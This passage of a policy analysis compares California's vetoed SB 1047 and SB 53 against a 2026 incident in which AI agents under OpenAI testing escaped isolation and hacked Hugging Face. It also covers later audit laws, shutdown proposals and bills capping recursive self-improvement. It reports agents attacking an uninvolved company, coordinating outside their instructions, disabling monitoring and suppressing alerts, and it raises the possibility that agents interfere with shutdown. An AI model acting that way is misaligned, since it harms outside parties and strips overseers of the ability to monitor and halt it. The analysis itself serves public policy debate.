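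| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | Framework describes how the developer uses third parties |
| Shutdown | Capability in place before training; written conditions for using it | Framework describes how the developer responds to critical safety incidents |

The Hugging Face breach fits the first two rows of the SB 1047 column well. Nobody had asked the agents to attack another company, though OpenAI might have argued that they were pursuing a goal its staff had given them. John Lindsay, OpenAI's witness at the hearing, declined to say whether the incident was legally a loss of control. He said the answer depended partly on whether a model was directed toward the objective it was given.

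The harder condition is that the incident must "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The better argument for Wiener is that the breach created a new danger, because agents with weakened safeguards were loose for several days inside the live systems of a platform that many other developers rely on. A strict reader could reply that the breach only revealed a danger that already existed. Hugging Face may not be critical infrastructure, but SB 1047 also covered damage from a model's largely unsupervised criminal conduct against any kind of target. A cautious company would probably have reported the breach, though a court might have found that it didn't have to.

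The bill also applied only to covered models and their derivatives. OpenAI's leading models had very likely passed the computing and cost thresholds by mid-2026. Anthropic's cases are less certain. Its witness, Kyla Guru, said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, and the models had used very basic techniques on what their instructions presented as test targets. At least some of those cases might have fallen outside both laws.

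Wiener's 72-hour deadline would have made little difference if it had started with the discovery of the breach. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, without naming the attacker. If OpenAI had learned of its role that day, its report would have been due on July 19, two days before it told the public. Under a 15-day deadline like the one in SB 53, the report would have been due on July 31.

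The June 27 alert matters more because, if it had counted as an incident, SB 1047 would have required a report by June 30, nine days before the recorded hacking began. SB 53's deadline would have fallen on July 12, when the attack was almost over. But OpenAI's staff had looked at the activity and decided it wasn't serious enough to stop the test, so they probably wouldn't have reported it. Even if they had reported it promptly, the attorney general would have had to ask a court to order a halt.

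The veto was only part of the reason for this gap in reporting. In 2025, before the last amendments to SB 53, a release from Wiener's office on the California Senate website said reportable incidents included major cyberattacks and "loss of model control". Lawmakers then added the injury condition, which *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* also notes. Without that condition, California might have had a law that covered the breach despite the veto.

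Anthropic's review is good evidence that reporting is useful, because the company found its own incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one. But reports that stay with the attorney general would not have the same effect. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes a version of SB 1047 in which a state division would have published anonymized incident reports, but lawmakers later removed that division. SB 53's yearly summaries might help other developers if they include the incidents that matter.

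### Whether audits would have found the weakness

Audits had the best chance of catching an ordinary security failure, and this incident was partly that. OpenAI had not used some long-established methods of isolating a network, and an experienced auditor might have noticed that without knowing how the agents would behave.

However, the audit might have come too early or too late. SB 1047 required developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2026, but it set no date for the first report. An audit could have finished in March, before the behavior emerged in May, or begun in September, after the breach. The state's rules for auditors were not due until January 2027, so the first auditors would have had to decide for themselves what to examine.

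Auditors would have checked compliance with the bill, whose cybersecurity duty was mainly to keep people from stealing, misusing or altering a model. It did not mention keeping a model from getting out. The developer also had to take "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks of critical harm, and an auditor could have treated containment as one of those. A less thorough auditor could have checked only that the company followed its written protocol.

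The outside investigation shows why a legal right to information might have been valuable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, looking mostly at events from July 7 to July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only that week. Mission Local gives the period as June 26 to July 13, but both periods began well after May.

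The investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of Encode AI, told Mission Local that they had done a good job but had not really discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures". SB 1047's auditors would have had to discuss those failures, because their reports had to include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. The attorney general could have demanded the full reports. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for key records, with little success.

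SB 1047's auditors might not have had all the access that METR thinks such an investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists that access as running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. SB 1047 would have given auditors unredacted "materials" as necessary for their work. A company could have argued that this meant documents, and that it didn't have to allow interviews or experiments on an unreleased model.

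The audits would therefore have been more likely to explain the breach than to prevent it. Calvin was fairly careful on this point, saying that with SB 1047 in force, the state "could have started to work around things like setting up mandatory audits".

### Whether the bill would have prevented the breach

SB 1047's strongest provision would have banned releasing unreasonably dangerous models or putting them to ordinary use, but it exempted uses "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model. The duty to assess a model's dangers first had the same exemption. OpenAI was evaluating its models when they escaped isolation. It might have lost the exemption if a court had found the evaluation unreasonable, given the weak isolation and reduced safeguards, but the ruling would have come long after the breach.

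The spring 2024 version of the bill had a stricter requirement than any in the text Newsom vetoed. If a developer could not show that its model was safe, it could not have started training the model while an unreasonable risk remained.

The duties that began before training, including the duty to have a shutdown capability, would still have applied during the test. OpenAI already seems to have had most of that capability, since Lindsay testified that the company stopped the tests and deactivated the unreleased model once it discovered the activity. In June, the company could have stopped the evaluation but chose not to.

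The requirement that developers describe in detail when they would order a full shutdown is more promising. If OpenAI had written in 2025 that it would stop when agents began coordinating outside their instructions, the staff on call might have had less discretion on June 27. But developers would have chosen these conditions themselves. A "full shutdown" also meant halting the training and operation of every copy the developer controlled, which for a public model would have cut off its users. A company would hardly have promised that over one suspicious alert. Pausing a single evaluation would have been enough, but the bill did not require a policy on that.

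Fear of penalties might have made OpenAI more careful. By then, SB 1047 would have allowed fines based on training cost for violations that harmed property or led to theft, even if the harm was far below $500 million. If OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care and Hugging Face had suffered damage as a result, OpenAI could have been fined many times SB 53's maximum. That would have been an incentive to isolate a test network properly, but it is less clear that it would have changed the decisions of researchers who did not think anything dangerous was happening.

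The breach is awkward for both sides because it came out of safety testing. Supporters of SB 1047 wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities, including hacking, and OpenAI was doing that. More tests with poor containment could have caused more breaches. Lindsay sensibly concluded that the answer was "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing", though OpenAI had an obvious interest in continuing to test. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, neither an audit nor a well-written protocol could have guaranteed that these agents stayed contained.

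### What each side says now

Wiener told Mission Local that people had dismissed the risks as science fiction, and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". The incident supports him on one important point, that models can autonomously attack outsiders, which people could still regard as hypothetical in 2024. Snow described the 2026 cases as the first publicly confirmed such attacks on the live systems of uninvolved parties. *Trust but Verify* also describes formerly hypothetical risks as "serious, documented concerns".

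SB 1047 was about mass casualties and enormous damage, and the Hugging Face breach caused neither. It gives someone who doubted in 2024 that AI would help cause a pandemic little reason to change their mind. Nor was it one of the "extreme misuse scenarios" or existential risks that the eight members of Congress who opposed the bill had complained about. However, the breach does make it harder to argue that developers can reliably control the models they test, which matters to all of these risks.

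Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, answered the criticism by pointing to SB 53, which she said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's yearly review does not cover the definition of an incident, so the Legislature would have to pass a new bill to correct the weakness that the breach exposed. In August, OpenAI itself asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, Newsom's own advisers recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*).

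Most members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047 did not answer Mission Local's questions or declined to comment. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren said they did not regret their opposition. Khanna still thinks the federal government should regulate AI, and he wants a federal institute to oversee reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the breach. His position is consistent, and the breach does not refute it, but the country still has no comprehensive federal AI law.

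An unnamed former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy "by about two years", but stressed that this was very rough. The estimate looks reasonable given when the bill's provisions took effect or could still do so. Safety plans became compulsory in January 2026, a year later than under SB 1047. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. If it restored the audits, broader incident reports and shutdown duty, the audits would start two years later than under SB 1047, and the other two provisions three years later. The average delay for the four provisions would be 27 months, though an urgency bill could reduce it.

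That calculation assumes SB 1047 would have survived intact. The bill did not apply "to the extent that it is preempted" by federal law. Companies might also have sued, for instance over the duty to publish their protocols. In September 2024, a federal appeals court sided with X, the social media company, against part of a California law that required platforms to report on how they moderate content. A similar challenge to SB 1047 might have failed, because a safety plan is a different kind of document, but it could have delayed the law.

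Lawmakers seem more likely than a court to have weakened SB 1047. In 2025 they cut audits and coverage of most near misses from SB 53, and they could have done the same to SB 1047 before its audits began. Removing a duty from a law in force is harder than leaving it out of a new one, so some of SB 1047 would probably have lasted, but perhaps not the definition Wiener's claim depends on. Two years is therefore a fair estimate for the bill as written, but a generous one if lawmakers had weakened it by July 2026.

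### The attorney general's suit

On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court without needing SB 1047. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, which he says makes it a public nuisance under state law. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

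The suit weakens the claim that the veto left California with no way to act. Existing law at least lets the state bring a case and seek some of the remedies SB 1047 offered, including court-ordered changes. But no court has yet accepted the nuisance argument in this case, and Bonta will have to persuade a judge that this old, broad doctrine covers a company's internal testing. Under SB 1047, he could have relied on a specific duty of reasonable care and compared OpenAI's conduct with its own written protocol. He could also have brought the nuisance claim, because the bill left other laws in place.

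Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). If he is right, a duty of reasonable care might have had some force before July. But he filed the suit in November, nearly four months after OpenAI's announcement, with much more information than the company's staff had used on June 27. The danger may not have been obvious to a state official reading a safety plan in the spring.

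Some of the complaint also relies on what OpenAI chose to reveal. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Another company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. A legal duty to report would make silence risky too, but SB 53 requires companies to report so few near misses that it does little to change that advice.

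## The return of the vetoed provisions in 2026

When Bonta sued OpenAI, California still did not require AI companies to hire an outside auditor or keep a working off switch. Newsom had vetoed both requirements in 2024. Two days after the suit, his administration recommended both, along with several powers that SB 1047 would not have given the state.

Most of these provisions are still only proposals. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI companies' safety claims, but neither law requires a company to use these checkers. The stronger measures exist only as recommendations and as bills introduced in December.

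### Two laws about auditors

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, lets California recognize independent verification organizations, which assess AI models and systems for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. Developers can choose whether to use one.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to the Governor of California, AB 1405's auditors check whether AI systems comply with state law, while SB 813's organizations assess how risky the systems are. A company could pass the compliance check but fail the risk assessment, because SB 53 mostly requires it to disclose its safety practices and follow its own plan.

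The bills were not a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. In mid-June, a month before anyone outside OpenAI knew about its agents, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) described a joint effort on standards for third-party assessments. Newsom had signed the audit bills by September 15, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

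SB 1047 would have required audits a year before the state had to issue rules for auditors. SB 813 would have the state recognize auditors first and require audits later, if ever. That answers the complaint that the auditing market was too immature in 2024, but it may keep the market small, since few people will start an auditing firm if no company has to hire one.

### The March and September orders

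On March 30, 2026, Newsom issued Executive Order N-5-26 on how California buys and uses AI. In a later order, he described its aim as protecting civil rights, civil liberties and privacy while making government more efficient. The R Street Institute argued that this order lacked the evidence Newsom had demanded in 2024.

The charge is only partly fair. Newsom's demand for empirical evidence in the veto message concerned a law that would bind private companies, whereas N-5-26 set terms for the state's own purchases. A buyer can reasonably ask for safeguards without first proving that a product is dangerous. Newsom had also said in 2024 that he wanted rules about sensitive data and critical decisions, and the state handles both. Still, a large customer's terms can shape what companies sell to everyone, and Newsom never applied "trajectory analysis" as a standard to all his AI policies.

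Executive Order N-9-26, of September 18, raises the same question more sharply because it concerns the duties he had vetoed. It set three deadlines for the Government Operations Agency:

- **November 16, 2026:** recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws.
- **May 1, 2027:** publish the criteria and application procedures for independent verification organizations under SB 813.
- **December 1, 2027:** complete the first set of duties under AB 1405 and begin the next.

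In the order, Newsom asked the agency to consider at least four changes for the November recommendations. Large frontier developers would have to host verification organizations inside their labs for periodic audits. Outsiders would verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file. Frontier models would need a "kill switch", which a verification organization would keep testing. The definition of a critical safety incident would expand to include loss of control, "covering recently reported incidents from large frontier developers".

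SB 1047 had a version of each of these provisions. Its auditors would have assessed developers annually instead of working onsite, but they would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The bill also would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to report many incidents that hurt nobody.

In the order, Newsom mostly cited events as his reasons: AI agents that had hacked companies, apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, and calls from within the industry to slow down. He didn't include a forecast of capabilities or ask for one, since the agency's task was to judge the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of the changes. The agency had 59 days to do this, whereas the experts he convened after the veto had taken 261 days to deliver their final report.

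### The November recommendations

The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. Four outside experts, none of whom had led the 2025 working group, advised on it. Alondra Nelson had run the White House science office under President Biden, and Jason Goldman had been an executive at Google and Twitter. Gillian Hadfield teaches at Johns Hopkins, and Rob Reich teaches at Stanford.

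The agency went further than Newsom's four questions. Under one of his proposals, verification organizations would have decided which standards were good enough for checking a company's documents. The report instead recommends that the state set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, drawing on national and international ones. SB 1047 had let each developer write its own protocol, subject to the duty of reasonable care. An agency's standards are easier to enforce than a company's own plan and easier to update than a statute, but they could also become the "burdensome or illogical rules" that Anthropic warned about in 2024.

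It is less clear who would have to follow the standards. The governor's summary refers to "all AI companies", but the reaction from AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, suggests that the report keeps the category of large frontier developer and widens it. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), AVERI agrees with the report that heavy spending on AI research should be enough to put a company in that category, whatever its revenue. The Carnegie Endowment proposed a similar spending test in 2025, which would cover a well-funded startup but not a small lab with one dangerous biology model.

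Independent testing would be mandatory throughout training, development and deployment. A CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost reports that the state would license the verification organizations and could revoke the license of any that lost its independence or expertise. The report also recommends that California consider assigning auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs that hire them. SB 1047's only safeguard against that pressure was a requirement that auditors be independent and follow best practices.

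Who pays the auditors and who selects them seems to have been left undecided. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the section on verification but noted that it leaves those questions to the Legislature. This matters because an auditor assigned by the state has less reason to please the company, though the company may still control what the auditor sees.

The report recommends funding CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. This fits awkwardly with its other recommendations. If audits stayed voluntary, the surcharge would discourage companies from buying them. If audits were mandatory, it would still reward companies for choosing cheaper ones, unless the state also set the fees.

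The report recommends wider incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours. The report also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

The recommendation on recursive self-improvement, or AI that designs its own successors, departs furthest from SB 1047. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit the practice. Bullock joked that the report was banning it. The governor's summary is milder. It proposes a "power to cap" recursive self-improvement, and officials might set the cap high or never impose one.

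The reactions in the press release from Newsom's office are all favorable. One advocate thought Newsom might become "one of the most important people in history" if the proposals became law. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project welcomed a power to require corrective action, which could matter more often than a power to shut a model down. In Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Reich says the labs' cafeterias get more oversight than their models. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged that the report had moved the discussion of independent evaluation forward. Cuéllar had co-led the 2025 working group, which also favored independent evaluation.

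### A state power to order a shutdown

Under SB 1047, developers would have controlled the shutdown capability, and the attorney general would have needed a judge to compel its use. The November report recommends that developers demonstrate such a capability and that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown themselves. According to Lost Coast Outpost, officials could do so when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

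An official could be mistaken, and many people may depend on the model. Shutting down all of its models would cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue about $27 million a day in lost sales. Counting only that cost, a one-day shutdown would be worthwhile if it had more than about a 5.5 percent chance of preventing $500 million in damage. Hospitals, banks and other customers would lose money too, so the true threshold is higher. A court hearing would catch some mistakes but could take longer than the emergency. The Legislature could let officials act at once and require them to justify the order to a judge within a few days.

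Officials would also need to know about the danger in time. If OpenAI had recognized the attack on Hugging Face when it began on July 9 and had used all of a 48-hour reporting period, officials would have learned of it on July 11, with two days of hacking left. But OpenAI stopped the tests itself once it discovered the activity, so an order would have added little. The power is meant for companies that keep running a system they know is dangerous.

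Some objections from 2024, especially Fei-Fei Li's concern about harm to open-source software, would return if lawmakers drafted the power to stop a model broadly. A new law could, like SB 1047, cover only copies the developer controls, but officials then could not stop a model whose weights someone had published or stolen.

The switch might also fail, since agents that can disable monitoring, as some did inside OpenAI, might interfere with a shutdown. Newsom's proposal for continuous outside testing is a sensible precaution, but the tests would also have to cover the switch's security, because a single mechanism that can halt every copy of a widely used model would be a tempting target for hackers.

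The power to shut down a company's main product could also be abused, because it would give a governor strong leverage in unrelated disputes. SB 1047's court requirement limited that risk. A shutdown order from California would also affect customers in every other state, which gives Congress a reason to preempt the law.

Bullock had expected the shutdown section to be "kind of silly" and was pleasantly surprised by what it said about using shutdown authority. *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026), an opinion article in the Santa Monica Daily Press, complains instead that a kill switch is not enough. Newsom's order had already partly addressed that complaint, because its other three changes would help the state find problems before it had to shut anything down.

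### Becerra and the December bills

Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, was slow to take a position. Three days after the September order, LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to Newsom's approach. After the election and the release of the recommendations, Becerra called them "a starting point that I will build on". He promised to work quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

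His list omits limits on recursive self-improvement. The omission may mean little, since he said he would adjust the rules further where the evidence called for it, but he has done less to endorse this recommendation than any of the others.

Legislators have been bolder. On December 7, the first day of the new session, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) identifies as Senate Bill 27. The bill would require large frontier developers to publish monthly, externally verified reports on how they divide computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists Bonta, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. Encode AI and the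 Secure AI Project also sponsored SB 53.

Accounts of its cap differ. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, describes a limit on the computing power companies use to develop recursive self-improvement. Data Governance Signal describes a cap on computing power for building more capable systems, which would apply to much more of a company's ordinary research. White adds that the Office of Emergency Services could limit the deployment of frontier models and require companies to do more safety research. Becker said he wanted the state to be able to "throttle" self-improvement before capabilities grew too fast for people to control.

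SB 27 was one of more than a dozen AI bills that day. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports on a proposal to station independent auditors at the companies building the most advanced models. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package with safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Other bills would expand SB 53's reporting rules and make developers liable for harm. According to Focal News, one would impose criminal liability on developers whose models escape human control. In 2024, lawmakers removed a much milder criminal provision from SB 1047, the penalty of perjury for a false safety certification.

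None of these bills has passed, and both SB 1047 and SB 53 lost important provisions on the way to the governor's desk.

### How late each provision is

An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028. The table uses that date for every duty that is not yet law, so the gaps shown for those duties are minimums unless lawmakers use a faster procedure. The California Legislature's summary of SB 1047 gives the date for CalCompute under that bill, and the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* gives the current date.

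| Provision | Date under SB 1047 | Arrived or due | Gap in months | Compared with SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | January 1, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 12 | Weaker; no state right to the full copy |
| Whistleblower protection for some employees | January 1, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 12 | Weaker; fewer employees |
| Incident reports, mostly after injury | January 1, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 12 | Weaker; 15 days, not 72 hours |
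| Reports of loss of control without injury | January 1, 2025 | **Not law**; recommended | 36 | Stronger; 48 hours |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | January 1, 2025 | **Not law**; recommended | 36 | Similar |
| Shutdown capability | January 1, 2025 | **Not law**; recommended | 36 | Stronger; developers must demonstrate it |
| Reasonable care and the bar on unreasonably risky release | January 1, 2025 | **Not law**; state safety standards are the nearest recommendation | 36, if standards count | Different; an agency sets the standard |
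| Mandatory outside audits | January 1, 2026 | **Not law**; recommended | 24 | Stronger; licensed auditors, all stages of development |
| Training-cost penalties, replaced by fines of up to $1 million | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | 0 | Much smaller, but no harm needed |
| Plan for CalCompute, if funded | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 12 | Similar |
| State rules for auditors | January 1, 2027 | May 1, 2027 (SB 813); December 1, 2027 (AB 1405) | 4 and 11 | Broader, but audits are voluntary |
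| Review of the computing threshold | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | 0 | Weaker; advice only |
| State power to order a shutdown | None; a court could order one | **Not law**; recommended | None to count | Exceeds SB 1047 |
| Limits on recursive self-improvement | None | **Not law**; recommended | None to count | Exceeds SB 1047 |

The provisions that returned within a year are mostly weaker versions of the originals. The ones that would match or exceed SB 1047 would come two or three years late, if at all. Neither the governor's summary nor CalMatters' list mentions the nine-member Board of Frontier Models or the customer checks at computing clusters.

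A special session could shorten the longer gaps. Newsom raised the possibility of one in September, and AVERI urged him to call it. A law from a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends, so if Becerra called one that finished on March 31, 2027, its laws would take effect on June 30. The delay would fall to about 30 months for the shutdown capability and 18 for mandatory audits.

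Requiring audits quickly would leave auditors little time to prepare, because the state doesn't have to publish its criteria for verification organizations until May 1. If audits became compulsory on June 30, applicants would have two months to apply, win approval and hire staff. Even a January 2028 start would give them only eight months. If Newsom had signed SB 813's framework in 2024 or 2025, California could probably have required audits sooner and with better-prepared auditors.

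### Whether the evidence or the incidents changed the policy

Newsom's defenders can argue that he did what he promised: he asked for expert advice, signed a disclosure law that followed some of it, and supported stronger rules once the risks were easier to see. The auditing bills were already advancing before the July breach, so the state was not merely reacting to news of it. The November proposals also draw on experience to improve on SB 1047, especially in how they address auditors' dependence on the labs. Newsom said California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and no AI system has yet caused one.

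Critics of the veto can point to the order's fourth request, which was to redefine reportable incidents to include those that had just happened. SB 1047's definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach from the start. Kuang notes that the September order came amid highly publicized alarm about AI. An Anthropic researcher had resigned that month, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and several industry leaders had backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. The governor, who likely had presidential ambitions, had political reasons to respond regardless of the evidence.

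The two accounts fit different provisions. New evidence explains the proposed reports on loss of control, because in 2024 nobody had publicly confirmed an AI agent attacking an uninvolved company. It explains the audits less well. The breach made outside checks look more urgent, but the argument that companies should not assess their own safety was just as strong in 2024, when the main obstacle was a lack of qualified auditors. The proposal to protect contractors has almost nothing to do with new evidence, since runaway agents did not make contractors better witnesses in 2026 than they had been in 2025. It would restore a protection that SB 1047 offered and that lawmakers cut from SB 53.

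Newsom had asked for an analysis of where AI was heading, but he changed his policy after a set of failures that companies had mostly disclosed by choice. If OpenAI had disclosed nothing in July, he might have had much less to cite in September. A policy of waiting for evidence depends on somebody producing it, and SB 53's reporting rules were too narrow to require OpenAI's disclosure.

The case for limiting recursive self-improvement is the hardest to reconcile with the veto. Agents have already broken into other companies' systems, but the uncontrollable explosion in capabilities that Becker describes is still a prediction. The governor's own summary calls recursive self-improvement a "potentially dangerous scenario". The prediction is better supported than it was in 2024, because AI now does more of the work of building AI. Even so, Newsom has released a recommendation to cap a technology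 because of what it might do next, which is the kind of argument many of SB 1047's supporters had asked him to accept two years earlier.
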